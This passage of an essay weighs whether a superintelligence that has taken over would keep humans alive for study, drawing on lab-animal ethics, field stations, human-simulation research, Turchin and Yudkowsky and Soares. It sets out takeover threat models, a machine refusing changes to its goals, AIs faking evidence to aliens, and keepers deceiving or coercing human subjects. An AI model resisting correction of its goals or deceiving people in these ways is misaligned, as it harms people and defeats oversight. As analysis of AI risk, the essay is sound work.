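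They also suggest that a machine that began with a drive to explore might replace it with such calculations, which would not distract it with useless puzzles. That seems right if the drive is only a means to other goals. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a machine whose only goal is to make titanium cubes would refuse to be changed into one that pursues happiness, because it would then make fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, a machine that wanted discoveries for their own sake would refuse to stop wanting them.

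The argument that a superintelligence would keep humans to study doesn't require it to be curious about them, because it could study them as a means to some other goal. The use of laboratory animals shows that keepers can maintain millions of subjects without being curious about them, but it isn't evidence that a superintelligence would want to learn about minds.

Relying on instrumental interest has a drawback, though. A machine that learns only in order to act has no use for information that would change none of its decisions, and that information may include most of what people find interesting about people.

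### What humans could be a stand-in for

If the superintelligence did want knowledge for its own sake, humans would have to compete with everything else it could find interesting. Schmidhuber once proposed giving AIs the single goal of finding simple explanations for whatever they observe. He expected such machines to value humans, who produce science and art. Yudkowsky replied at a conference in 2009, in an argument he and Soares repeat in *Taking the AI’s Perspective*, that the machine could build devices that turn a short number, called a seed, into long and complicated output, and then reveal the seed. The output would look like noise until the seed explained all of it. The machine could collect such explanations far faster this way than by talking to people.

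A designer could try to prevent this by rewarding only explanations of things the machine had not made, but the machine could still study storms, ant colonies and distant galaxies instead of humans. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about a machine that values symmetry. It might value the human body for its rough symmetry, but it could rearrange the same atoms into something much more symmetrical. If it somehow preferred human symmetry, it could clone the most symmetrical person alive. They think this applies equally to machines that value truth, which Musk hopes to build.

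This shows that humans are unlikely to be the best subject, but they only have to be among the best. When studying one subject yields less and less, a sensible researcher turns to the next before exhausting the first. Biologists favour mice but also study zebrafish, frogs and walruses. A superintelligence would give humans some attention as long as its first insights from them were more valuable than the next ones from elsewhere. The objection is strong against a machine like the seed collector, which can pursue one measurable goal without diminishing returns, but weaker against one with broad interests.

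A superintelligence with an instrumental interest in humans would probably study them as a stand-in for aliens. In biologists' terms, its target would be how an intelligent species comes to build thinking machines, and its scope would be every such species it might meet. Critics in the 2012 LessWrong discussion suggested alternatives to studying humans. The superintelligence could study other AIs, which would exist anyway and might vary more than humans do. It could design new life forms to test particular hypotheses, whereas human history happened only once. It could also study how intelligence evolves in other animals.

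The defender of the argument replied that human history is irreplaceable, and that a study without humans would omit some of the most interesting parts of the machine's own origin. A natural example is also scientifically useful, because a mind built for an experiment reflects its builder's assumptions about minds and may not reveal where those assumptions are wrong. Humans evolved without any help from the superintelligence, as aliens would have.

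Humanity is only one natural example of a species that builds civilisations, so studying it would reveal little about how much such species vary. For questions about how civilisations arise, eight billion humans count as a single observation because they all share one origin. The example is also biased, because any superintelligence that looks into its past will find a species that built it, even if hardly any species ever build one.

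The history of laboratory animals gives mixed support to the idea that humans would be good subjects. Researchers keep returning to species they already know well, and humans are probably the best-documented species on Earth. But researchers also choose animals for convenience, including how fast they breed, and humans breed far more slowly than even guinea pigs, which mice replaced.

### Predicting people from existing data

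A superintelligence could find humans worth studying without needing living ones, if records or human simulations were good enough. A human simulation is a computation that reproduces a human mind or behaviour in enough detail to stand in for a person. Researchers have already built rough simulations of human behaviour.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, describe Centaur, one of the most ambitious models of human behavior. They gathered data from 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices, and rewrote each experiment as text. They then further trained Meta's language model Llama to predict each choice from the instructions and what the participant had done so far. They held back a tenth of the participants for testing.

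On average, Centaur gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a new participant made, compared with 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for psychologists' own models, each designed for one kind of task. These are geometric averages, which penalise confident mistakes heavily. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted behaviour in some experiments it had not trained on, including a spaceship task retold with magic carpets and a set of logic problems, a kind of task absent from its training data. When the team had it play a gambling game by itself, its average score was close to the human average.

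Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur was exploiting patterns in the answers without understanding the tasks. They chose four tasks on which it had done especially well and either deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to always choose the letter J. A model that followed this order would have predicted the human choices very badly, because the participants had never received it. Centaur still predicted the human choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks, though less well than with the real instructions. On two of the tasks, it outperformed the specialised models even when Liu and Ding removed everything except the list of choices.

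Other critics tested whether Centaur has human limitations. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and his colleagues found Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times very different from a person's. Critics have complained, for example, that it can recall far more digits than a person can.

A model can therefore predict much of what people do without working the way a human mind does. If a superintelligence only wanted to know what humans would do, such a model might be enough. If it wanted to know how an evolved mind works, it would need to study something other than Centaur.

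### What simulated people get wrong

In research published in 2026, a team led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar had GPT-4, a model from 2023, predict the results of 70 American experiments with almost 120,000 participants. According to a commentary by Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology, GPT-4 was often good at ranking treatments by how well they worked, but it predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Combining its forecasts with human forecasts worked better than using either alone.

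Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether lifelike answers are a sign of accurate predictions. They used data from an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries gave their views on climate change, most of them after a task or message meant to influence them. Three small language models each simulated every participant's answers. The language models' errors on individual answers were only 7% larger than those of simple statistical models, but their errors in estimating how much each task or message changed people's answers were more than twice as large, at about 9 percentage points instead of 4. Choosing the prompt that made individual answers most accurate usually made the estimates of these changes worse.

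One reason was that the simulated people were too consistent. Among real participants, belief in climate change barely predicted action (a correlation of 0.11). In one model's simulated answers, the correlation was 0.39, and with one prompt it rose to 0.75.

Other simulations have similar problems. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), written for the Pew Research Center, reports that simulated survey respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) describes a study in which "digital twins", simulations of particular people, did not yet reproduce those people's views.

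Many of these errors will probably shrink. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately language models simulate people as the models grow. With more computing power, models steadily improved at predicting opinions, choices in psychology experiments and answers to later rounds of a long-running American survey. But for at least a third of the psychology experiments, including some about taking risks, the team does not expect more computing power alone to help. They estimate that accuracy on the long-running survey would level off at about 77%. A model's general ability was also less closely tied to how well it predicted opinions in Pakistan and Myanmar than in Canada, probably because the training text contains less about the first two countries.

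These studies used models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, and no current model is a superintelligence. Their results are better evidence of what is missing from existing text than of what a superintelligence could work out. If a superintelligence found the existing record inadequate, it could also collect more data while people were still alive, by scanning brains and running its own experiments.

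### Checking a simulation against real people

Living humans would be most clearly useful for checking simulations. Li and Ji's results show that a simulation can look right on familiar questions and still be wrong about what an intervention would do. Checking its prediction about a new intervention requires trying the intervention on real people or already having results from something similar. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, conclude that simulated subjects are unreliable as replacements. They recommend using a model's predictions alongside human data, which can make the results more precise.

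The animal record supports this, since regulators may still ask for animal tests of a chemical unlike any that AI models have learned from.

A superintelligence might be able to avoid this limit by simulating the causes of human behavior. Centaur learned which choices tend to follow which situations. A whole-brain simulation would compute the activity of the brain's cells, so its answers to new questions would arise in much the same way as a person's. Nobody has built such a simulation of a human brain. If a superintelligence did, it could correct the simulation against living people until the remaining errors no longer mattered. In that case, it might need to study living humans intensively, but only for a short time.

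Simulated subjects would also be easier to experiment on. A superintelligence could copy a simulated person, treat one copy and leave the other alone, and the two would be more alike than even inbred mice. It could also pause an experiment or restart it from the same moment, which is impossible with a living subject. Living people would have an advantage if an accurate simulation used much more power than the roughly 100 watts a human body uses.

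### One generation or billions of years

In the 2012 discussion, the sceptic thought one generation of humans would yield more than enough data. The defender expected humans to stay useful for billions of years. In the defender's view, aliens could threaten the superintelligence's existence, and humans are such an important clue about aliens that they would be hard to exhaust as a source of data.

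The gap is understandable because a small difference in how quickly learning slows down makes an enormous difference over time. If each generation of humans taught the superintelligence half as much as the one before, all the generations after the tenth would together add about a thousandth of the total. If instead the second generation taught it half as much as the first, the third a third as much as the first, and so on, it would never finish learning. But 10,000 generations, or about 250,000 years, would teach it only 3.3 times as much as the first ten, so its interest would last only if keeping humans took almost no resources.

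To illustrate how such an interest might end, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a machine that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. With a billion galaxies available, it might use up one of them over a million years trying every plausible recipe. Once it expected almost no further improvement, it would fill the other galaxies with the best cheesecake it had found and never experiment again. Boredom, which a human might expect it to feel, would not serve any of its goals.

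A million years would be a long reprieve by human standards, since our species is only about 300,000 years old. But a machine with a galaxy's resources could answer its questions about humans very quickly.

Humans could stay interesting for longer if they kept changing, as Musk expects them to. The superintelligence would then have to keep enough of them, with enough freedom, for them to develop in ways it could not predict. If it studied humans to learn about aliens, that interest would probably fade once it met some. The defender in 2012 conceded that human history would then matter less, because the machine could study the aliens themselves.

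Scientists have been interested in laboratory mice for more than a century, while hospitals needed frogs for pregnancy tests for about 30 years. Both periods are too short to support conclusions about millions of years.

### The value of keeping options open

The best reason to expect a superintelligence to keep some humans alive is that it could still kill them later, but might be unable to bring them back once they were dead. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Alexey Turchin addresses this argument to an AI that has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent. He points out that it may later find uses for humans that it can't yet foresee, such as in simulations of how civilisations develop or as something to trade with aliens.

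Turchin also argues that waiting would take little material. He estimates that a space habitat would need 10 tonnes of material per person, or about 100 billion tonnes for everyone alive. The Earth weighs about 60 billion times as much and makes up only half of the easily reached solid material in the inner solar system, so keeping everyone would take less than one part in 100 billion of that material.

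The reasoning can be put as a simple rule. The superintelligence should keep humans if

p × g > c

where p is the chance that it will one day face a question that only humans can help to answer, g is how much the answer would be worth, and c is the cost of keeping them. Both g and c are shares of everything it could achieve with that material.

Suppose that p and g are each one in a million, so the expected benefit of keeping everyone is 10⁻¹², or one part in a trillion. Suppose also that a tonne of records and frozen embryos would provide 90% of that benefit, and that adding a colony of 5,000 living people would raise it to 99.9%. The remaining eight billion people would add the last 0.1%:

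| What the superintelligence keeps | Benefit this adds | Cost this adds |
|---|---|---|
| Records and frozen embryos | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻²² |
| 5,000 living people as well | 10⁻¹³ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Everyone else as well | 10⁻¹⁵ | 7 × 10⁻¹² |

To a superintelligence that already had the records and embryos, the colony would still be worth more than 20,000 times its cost. Keeping everyone else would cost nearly 7,000 times what it was worth.

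These numbers are invented, and the result for everyone outside the colony depends on them. If p were 1% instead of one in a million, every benefit in the table would be 10,000 times larger, and the benefit of keeping all eight billion people would barely exceed the cost. It would take a much larger change in the numbers to overturn the result for the colony. On material costs alone, even a very slight expectation that humans might be useful justifies keeping a few thousand.

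### Costs that the example leaves out

Leaving people where they live would take far more resources than moving them into habitats. Turchin estimates that the Earth makes up half of the easily reached material, and he ranks preserving it as the most resource-intensive strategy, though he adds that the Earth's gravity may make it harder to mine than asteroids. A machine that surrounded the Sun to collect its energy would also freeze the Earth unless it let some light through or supplied heat.

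Humans might also be dangerous to a superintelligence, because a species that has built one could build another, and the rival might take everything from the first. In the example above, keeping the colony would stop being worthwhile if it raised the chance of such a loss by one in a trillion. Turchin replies that a machine can protect itself by becoming indestructible, without killing anyone. It could also keep computers out of the colony and watch it closely. Eight billion free people would be harder to watch, so this danger is another reason to keep only a few, or only frozen embryos.

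Like human extinction, melting a glacier or destroying a beetle species is irreversible, and either loss might turn out to matter. A machine that took this seriously would try to keep a sample of everything, much as seed banks preserve crop varieties without keeping every field where farmers grow them.

Turchin asks that if the superintelligence must kill humanity, it do so reversibly, by freezing people's brains or at least scanning them. A machine that could revive people from frozen brains or scans could kill them and still be able to study them later. It would be in the same position as the mouse laboratories of 2020, which killed mice of kinds they expected to need again.

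The animal record therefore supports the idea that keepers value their options, but it weakens the claim that this protects living subjects. Even good copies, such as people raised from frozen embryos, would lack the memories of anyone now alive. A superintelligence would have a reason to keep existing people only if it cared about that difference or needed those memories for its research.

### Observers it may meet later

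Discussions of AI risk in 2025 and 2026 included another reason for a superintelligence to keep its makers alive that does not depend on studying them. It might one day meet other civilisations, or the machines they built, and they might judge it by how it had treated humans. Turchin had similarly suggested in his message to future AIs that aliens could take the survival of humans as evidence that a machine was trustworthy.

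The argument often begins with economist Robin Hanson's model of why astronomers see no aliens. Hanson and his colleagues propose that some civilisations expand through space very quickly, but that they are rare and young, so light from most of them has not yet reached Earth. If so, a superintelligence from Earth could expect to meet one eventually, perhaps within hundreds of millions of years. Sparing humans would take few resources, and would be a precaution in case that civilisation is powerful and punishes or shuns machines that killed their makers.

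The weight a superintelligence gave this would depend on how it made decisions. If it considered only the effects of its actions, it would spare humans if it expected someone to find out and respond. If it thought that distant machines reason as it does, it might treat its own choice as settling theirs too. It would then have a reason to spare its makers if it preferred a universe in which such machines show restraint. If it treated its actions as evidence about what kind of agent it is, this could favour either choice, because killing humans might be evidence of the ruthlessness that helps a machine survive.

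Some versions replace the aliens with whoever might be running the universe as a simulation. A superintelligence that suspected it was being tested might behave well in case it was. It could also decide to ignore such remote possibilities, because otherwise anyone could manipulate it by inventing them. Turchin answers that the chance of being in a simulation may not be remote.

Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested that advanced AIs might decide whether to trust each other by inspecting each other's minds. How a machine had treated its makers would then matter much less. Defenders reply that a machine that opens its mind to a stranger risks revealing weaknesses the stranger could exploit, and that a more advanced machine could fake what it shows.

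A superintelligence could fake evidence about humans as well. If aliens could not easily tell living, healthy people from convincing recordings, it could kill everyone and keep the recordings. But if sparing humans takes as few resources as Turchin estimates, even a ruthless machine could easily do it, so doing it would be weak evidence of good character. Treating humans very generously would be more convincing but would take more resources.

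Aliens might also care about the information more than the people. In *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the most plausible story they know of in which humans continue to exist after a superintelligence takes over. The superintelligence kills everyone but keeps records, and much later sells a copy to aliens, who run digital humans for their own purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares do not consider this a happy ending.

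The observers who have helped laboratory animals, as Congress helped the chimpanzees, all had power over the laboratories and some concern for the animals, and they were present while the animals were alive. Aliens who arrived in a few hundred million years would be too late to help anyone living now, unless the superintelligence had expected them from the start and believed they would care.

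## How humans kept for study would be treated

A superintelligence could study humans in three main ways. It could confine them and experiment on them, as laboratories do with mice. It could watch them where they live, as field researchers do with wild chimpanzees. Or it could create simulated people and experiment on those. It might well do all three, because it could learn things from each method that it couldn't learn from the others.

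### Captivity

A superintelligence that confined humans would probably use each one repeatedly, as laboratories do with the horses they keep for blood. Laboratories kill most mice after one experiment, partly because a new mouse takes only weeks to grow. A human takes almost two decades to reach adulthood, so a keeper that needed adults would have reason to use each one many times.

Repeated use would let people live longer but put them through more experiments. European law limits the reuse of animals for that reason. A superintelligence that could heal its subjects completely would have no scientific reason for such a limit, because a healed person would be as useful as a new one.

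### Watching people where they live

Musk imagines a superintelligence watching human wars and taking notes, and some evidence suggests that being watched can help animals. Much of it comes from Taï National Park in Ivory Coast, where researchers have studied chimpanzees since 1979. For *Long-term research sites as refugia*, Campbell and colleagues (2011) surveyed the park's monkeys and duikers (small antelopes) and recorded the trails, camps, snares and empty cartridges that poachers had left. Animals were more common and signs of poaching were rarer closer to the research area. *Study Shows Field Research Protects Wildlife* (Stoinski, 2011) reports that signs of poaching were up to 15 times as common outside the area, and that closeness to the researchers was the only factor consistently linked to the animals' presence.

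A second team, N'Goran, Boesch and colleagues, surveyed the whole park between 2006 and 2008, walking about 630 kilometres and meeting 202 groups of monkeys. In *Hunting, Law Enforcement, and African Primate Conservation* (2012), they reported up to 100 times as many monkeys per square kilometre near the research station and a tourist site as in the park's south-east. The south-east is also closer to cities and has more people living around it, so the team used a statistical model to separate the possible causes. Distance from the research and tourist sites still strongly predicted the number of monkey groups, but the number of days armed guards had patrolled nearby did not. Patrols may still have helped, since the park sent guards to the places with the most hunting.

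Researchers may also have settled where animals were already plentiful. A station in Cameroon allows a partial check, because it opened in 1993, closed in 1999 for lack of money and reopened in 2016. *Thirty years of arboreal wildlife trends in an African rainforest* (Dehaudt, Bose and colleagues, 2025) compares counts of 12 kinds of monkeys, hornbills and parrots from before and after the closure. Ten of the 12 became more common between 1995 and 1999. By 2017, four of the five monkey species were scarcer than when the station closed, though the larger hornbills had held steady. After the station reopened, no species recovered and several declined further. The study had no comparison sites. The team suggests that hunting had become more commercial and that hunters had switched from snares to guns, which kill animals in trees more effectively.

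The broadest evidence comes from Eppley, Reuter and colleagues (2024), in *Tropical field stations yield high conservation return on investment*. They surveyed the leaders of 157 field stations, most of whom said their station reduced hunting. Station leaders have an obvious interest in saying so, but satellite images partly support them. Forest loss near 153 stations was 17.6% lower than in similar places 5 to 50 kilometres away. The difference was clearest in Africa, while in Asia and the Americas it was small enough to be due to chance.

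Researchers probably often protect the animals around them, mainly by being there. Ohio State University's *Protecting endangered monkeys from poachers, habitat loss* (2024) reports that in 30 years the Taï monkey project left its station unstaffed for only one day, because of fighting in nearby Liberia. Poachers killed 18 endangered monkeys that day. Piel and colleagues (2015) found that in a part of Tanzania with no legal protection, snares were more common further from the researchers' base.

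But researchers at Taï protect monkeys from other people, and don't want to eat the monkeys or farm the land themselves. For humans, the main danger would be the superintelligence's own plans for the Earth, and its presence as an observer would not stop it from carrying them out. A closer comparison would be a research station whose owner also wanted to clear the forest for cocoa, as farmers have done in many of Ivory Coast's protected areas. The Taï evidence would be more relevant if there were several superintelligences, since one that was studying humans might keep the others away.

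Even that protection might require the observer to be present. *What animals do not do or fail to find*, an article on studying animal minds in the wild, points out that camera traps and sound recorders let scientists study animals without committing to protect them from poachers over the long term. A superintelligence could presumably watch the whole planet through small sensors. Protection also depends on the interest lasting, and three quarters of the stations in Eppley's survey relied at least partly on one-off grants.

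Observation can harm the animals too. To watch great apes closely, researchers spend years getting them used to people, and the apes can then catch human diseases. *An ounce of prevention is better* (Gogarten, Düx and colleagues, 2024) links human respiratory viruses to severe outbreaks among the Taï chimpanzees, including one in 1999 that killed six of a group of 32. Staff there now get vaccinated, spend five days in quarantine, wear masks and keep their distance. *Outbreaks of human respiratory syncytial virus in wild gorillas* (2026) describes such infections as a continuing risk at research sites. *The what and where of primate field research* warns that apes that have lost their fear of people may also be easier to hunt.

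An observer who wants to see natural behaviour also has a reason not to help. Primatologists used to feed wild apes to win their trust, but largely stopped when they realised the food greatly changed the apes' behaviour. A superintelligence studying how human societies cope with famine or war would learn less if it ended them. People under observation might keep their homes, families and freedom, and so be far better off than in a laboratory, but most of their present troubles would continue.

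### Simulated people and mind crime

A superintelligence that studied simulated humans instead of living ones might still harm conscious beings. Bostrom (2014) writes in *Superintelligence* that a very detailed simulation of a human mind might itself be conscious. A superintelligence that wanted to understand human psychology and society could create trillions of these minds, place them in simulated surroundings, expose them to various stimuli and record how they react. It might destroy them once it had learned what it wanted, which Bostrom compares to the way scientists routinely kill laboratory rats when an experiment is over.

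Bostrom calls this mind crime, because the harm happens inside the machine's own computations, where people are likely to overlook it. If simulated humans matter morally as much as living ones, he writes, the outcome might be equivalent to genocide, with far more victims than any genocide in history. One trillion simulations would be more than 120 for each person now alive. At their 2023 rate, European laboratories would take about 125,000 years to use one trillion animals.

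He does not argue that creating conscious simulations is always wrong. Much would depend on how they lived, especially on how good or bad their experiences were. Someone who believes that a computation can never be conscious will think a simulation has no victims, however detailed it is.

A superintelligence might also create such minds without meaning to. In an article on mind crime for the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, Yudkowsky notes that the most accurate way to predict a person may be a model detailed enough to be a person too. An efficient predictor could avoid this by considering many possibilities at once, without simulating any one human completely. But its calculations might still resemble a mind enough to be conscious. A machine trying to understand aliens could create conscious models of them for the same reason.

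As a safeguard, Yudkowsky proposes a test that sorts programs into "definitely not a person" and "don't know". The test may put programs that aren't people in the "don't know" group, but it must never clear a program that is a person. A test that cleared nothing would meet this requirement, but a useful one has to clear some good models of humans, which are the hardest cases to be sure about. He also suggests that an AI that had to run such models could store them afterwards instead of deleting them, and make sure that they were happy or at least did not suffer.

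Nobody alive today should expect to survive by being simulated. As Yudkowsky points out, a model can be a person without being the person it represents. A superintelligence could therefore harm a great many simulated people without preserving anyone.

### Which limits would carry over

Laboratories feed their animals well and keep them clean partly because sick or frightened animals give unreliable results. A superintelligence would need only to be a competent scientist to do the same, but what competence requires depends on how it studies people:

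| | Captivity | Observation in place | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and health | Good, unless the experiment is about hunger or illness | Whatever people manage for themselves | Whatever the experiment specifies |
| Company | Family or friends, unless they complicate the measurements | Unchanged | Real or imitated, if a subject cannot tell the difference |
| Pain | Relieved where it would distort the results | Left alone | Left out where it is irrelevant |
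| End of the study | Death, reuse or release | The observer stops watching | Deletion or storage |

Simulation allows the widest range of treatment. A keeper could remove a simulated person's pain more completely than any drug could, or repeat the same painful hour a million times with small changes.

The limits that burden research are the ceiling on severe, lasting pain, the near-ban on experiments on great apes, the requirement to weigh harm against benefit, and the retirement of animals no longer needed. The demand for these limits came mostly from people outside the laboratories, who could make scientists comply because governments controlled licences and funding. Humans kept for study would need either a similar outside protector, such as a second superintelligence that cared about them, or a keeper that cared about them itself.

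Some of the rules that restrict animal research might not help humans even if a superintelligence copied them. The European Union protects great apes because they are close to humans and have advanced social skills. A machine that protected whatever was closest to itself might protect other AIs rather than humans. Evaluators judge whether a project's benefits justify the harm, but the people who benefit write the rules and choose the evaluators. A superintelligence that valued its own knowledge far more than it minded human suffering could approve almost any experiment, even after an honest review.

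The duty to use the species least able to suffer would be more useful. A superintelligence would have to use mice or cell cultures for any question that could be answered with them, and use humans only for questions about humans. But even this duty applies only where the substitute gives satisfactory results.

### The three Rs applied to humans

When breeders produce animals to order, replacement and reduction mostly mean that fewer animals are born, and no living animal dies because a laboratory ordered fewer. Humans already exist, so if the superintelligence keeps them only because they are useful as subjects, each replacement weakens its reason to keep them and each reduction lowers the number it needs.

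A measurement technique that halved the standard deviation would cut the number of people needed for an experiment from 126 to about 32. An animal welfare committee would welcome that reduction, but a person whose survival depended on being useful would have reason to fear it.

Conscious simulations would not count as replacement in Russell and Burch's sense, because they could feel. Replacing one living person with a thousand of them would also violate the principle of reduction.

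Refinement is the only one of the three Rs that improves a subject's life, but it can also shorten it, since a humane endpoint usually means an earlier death. Limits on reuse are also meant to spare animals suffering, yet a person might prefer a second unpleasant experiment to being killed. Under Russell and Burch's principles, researchers try to cause less suffering, but subjects have no right to go on living.

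### What humans can do that mice cannot

Humans can talk, which makes them easier to study and their suffering easier to detect. A person can say that a drug is making them dizzy long before it affects their movements. Such reports would let a keeper relieve pain sooner and more precisely, but a keeper that didn't care could collect them as data without acting on them. A machine that could read brain activity accurately might not need people to report their symptoms.

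Speech could also lead to worse treatment. People who know they are being studied may change their behaviour, and they can warn one another. A keeper that wanted natural behaviour would therefore have a reason to deceive its subjects or keep them apart that it would not have with mice.

Consent protects a person only if the researcher accepts that a refusal settles the matter. Refusals can bias a study, because people who volunteer differ from people who don't, so results from volunteers alone may be wrong for everyone else. The prisoners on whom Nazi doctors experimented could speak and refuse, and they belonged to the same species as the doctors, but this did not protect them. American judges set out the Nuremberg Code only after the doctors had lost their power.

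A keeper that needed humans to cooperate would have a better practical reason to treat them kindly. Gogarten and colleagues note that great apes remember bad experiences, and that a single injection from a blowpipe can make them wary of researchers again. Field scientists therefore mostly collect samples from droppings, urine and scraps of chewed food. Humans also remember, and they can hide information, sabotage an experiment or refuse to try, so a keeper that wanted honest answers or sustained effort would have reason to earn their trust.

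A superintelligence could also get people to cooperate by rationing what they drink, as laboratories do with monkeys, by threatening their families, or by persuading them that the work was their own idea. Threats may work badly when the task requires people to be creative or frank, so those who supplied that kind of data might live fairly well. Someone kept for research on their liver would gain much less, because the research would not depend on their cooperation.

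Humans also made the AI, which alone gives it a reason to find them interesting, especially if it wants to understand its origins. But this interest might lead it to take them apart more carefully. Having made one AI, humans might also build a rival, so a cautious keeper could restrict them more tightly than laboratory mice.

An AI trained on human writing might have learned to care about people. Of all the differences between humans and laboratory animals, this is the most likely to give a keeper a reason to protect its subjects when doing so hinders the research. Even slight concern might be enough, because a superintelligence could support a few thousand people with a tiny share of its resources.

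In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that wanted to preserve humans would have other preferences too, and would probably alter the humans to suit those preferences. They compare this AI to people who care about nature but, given the power, might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat their hosts alive. An AI with something like curiosity and something like a wish to conserve could keep a version of humanity edited to its taste.

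Yudkowsky and Soares also list ways in which an AI could care about "free people getting what they want" and still produce a bad result. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might let them develop but steer them towards its own odd preferences. Or it might move their digitised brains into a simulated world and leave them alone, and the first people to master that world would become dictators for as long as the stars lasted. They offer these as examples, not predictions, and expect that an AI would not get even this close to caring.

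A list of bad outcomes cannot show how likely they are. Human concern for animals is partial and inconsistent, but it has done some animals a lot of good. Retired chimpanzees live in groups at a sanctuary, and thousands of beagles went to private homes. Both cases still fit Yudkowsky and Soares's argument to some extent, since the sanctuary does not let its chimpanzees breed, and breeders had already shaped the beagles to be small and mild. The people who helped these animals were also mammals, with similar needs for food, company and freedom from pain. An AI that had learned about those needs from text might understand them perfectly without giving them the same importance.

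### Whether being kept could be worse than death

European law requires laboratories to kill an animal that is likely to remain in moderate or severe pain, which implies that life can be worse than death for an animal. If that can be true of a rat, it can probably be true of a person. Musk's plan reminded Shin of a 1967 short story that depends on the same idea, in which a computer keeps five people alive to torture them.

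A superintelligence could also make suffering last much longer than a laboratory can. A mouse with a painful tumour dies within weeks or months. A keeper with far better medicine could heal a person and repeat the experiment, and a simulated person wouldn't have to age. Some of the suffering might have nothing to do with research. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence might threaten to mistreat simulated minds to blackmail somebody who cared about them.

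A keeper that wanted only knowledge would have no reason to cause pain it learned nothing from. Suppose that 8.7% of the people in a colony suffered severely, the same as the share of severe uses of animals in European laboratories in 2023, and that everyone else had a life worth living. The colony would be worse than no colony only if the severe lives were, on average, more than ten times as bad as the others were good. Some people would accept weighing lives against each other this way. Others think that no number of pleasant lives can justify forcing even one person to live in agony.

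Staying alive also means that conditions could improve. Many people in prison camps or with painful illnesses have wanted to go on living, partly because they hoped for something better. Some of the Alamogordo chimpanzees lived to reach the sanctuary, but about half apparently died first, even though people outside were suing on their behalf.

A person, unlike a chimpanzee, could judge whether their life was still worth living and say so. A keeper that cared about its subjects could ask them, and let them die if they wished. A keeper that cared only about its data would have a reason to keep them alive against their wishes, because a subject's early death would leave the results incomplete.
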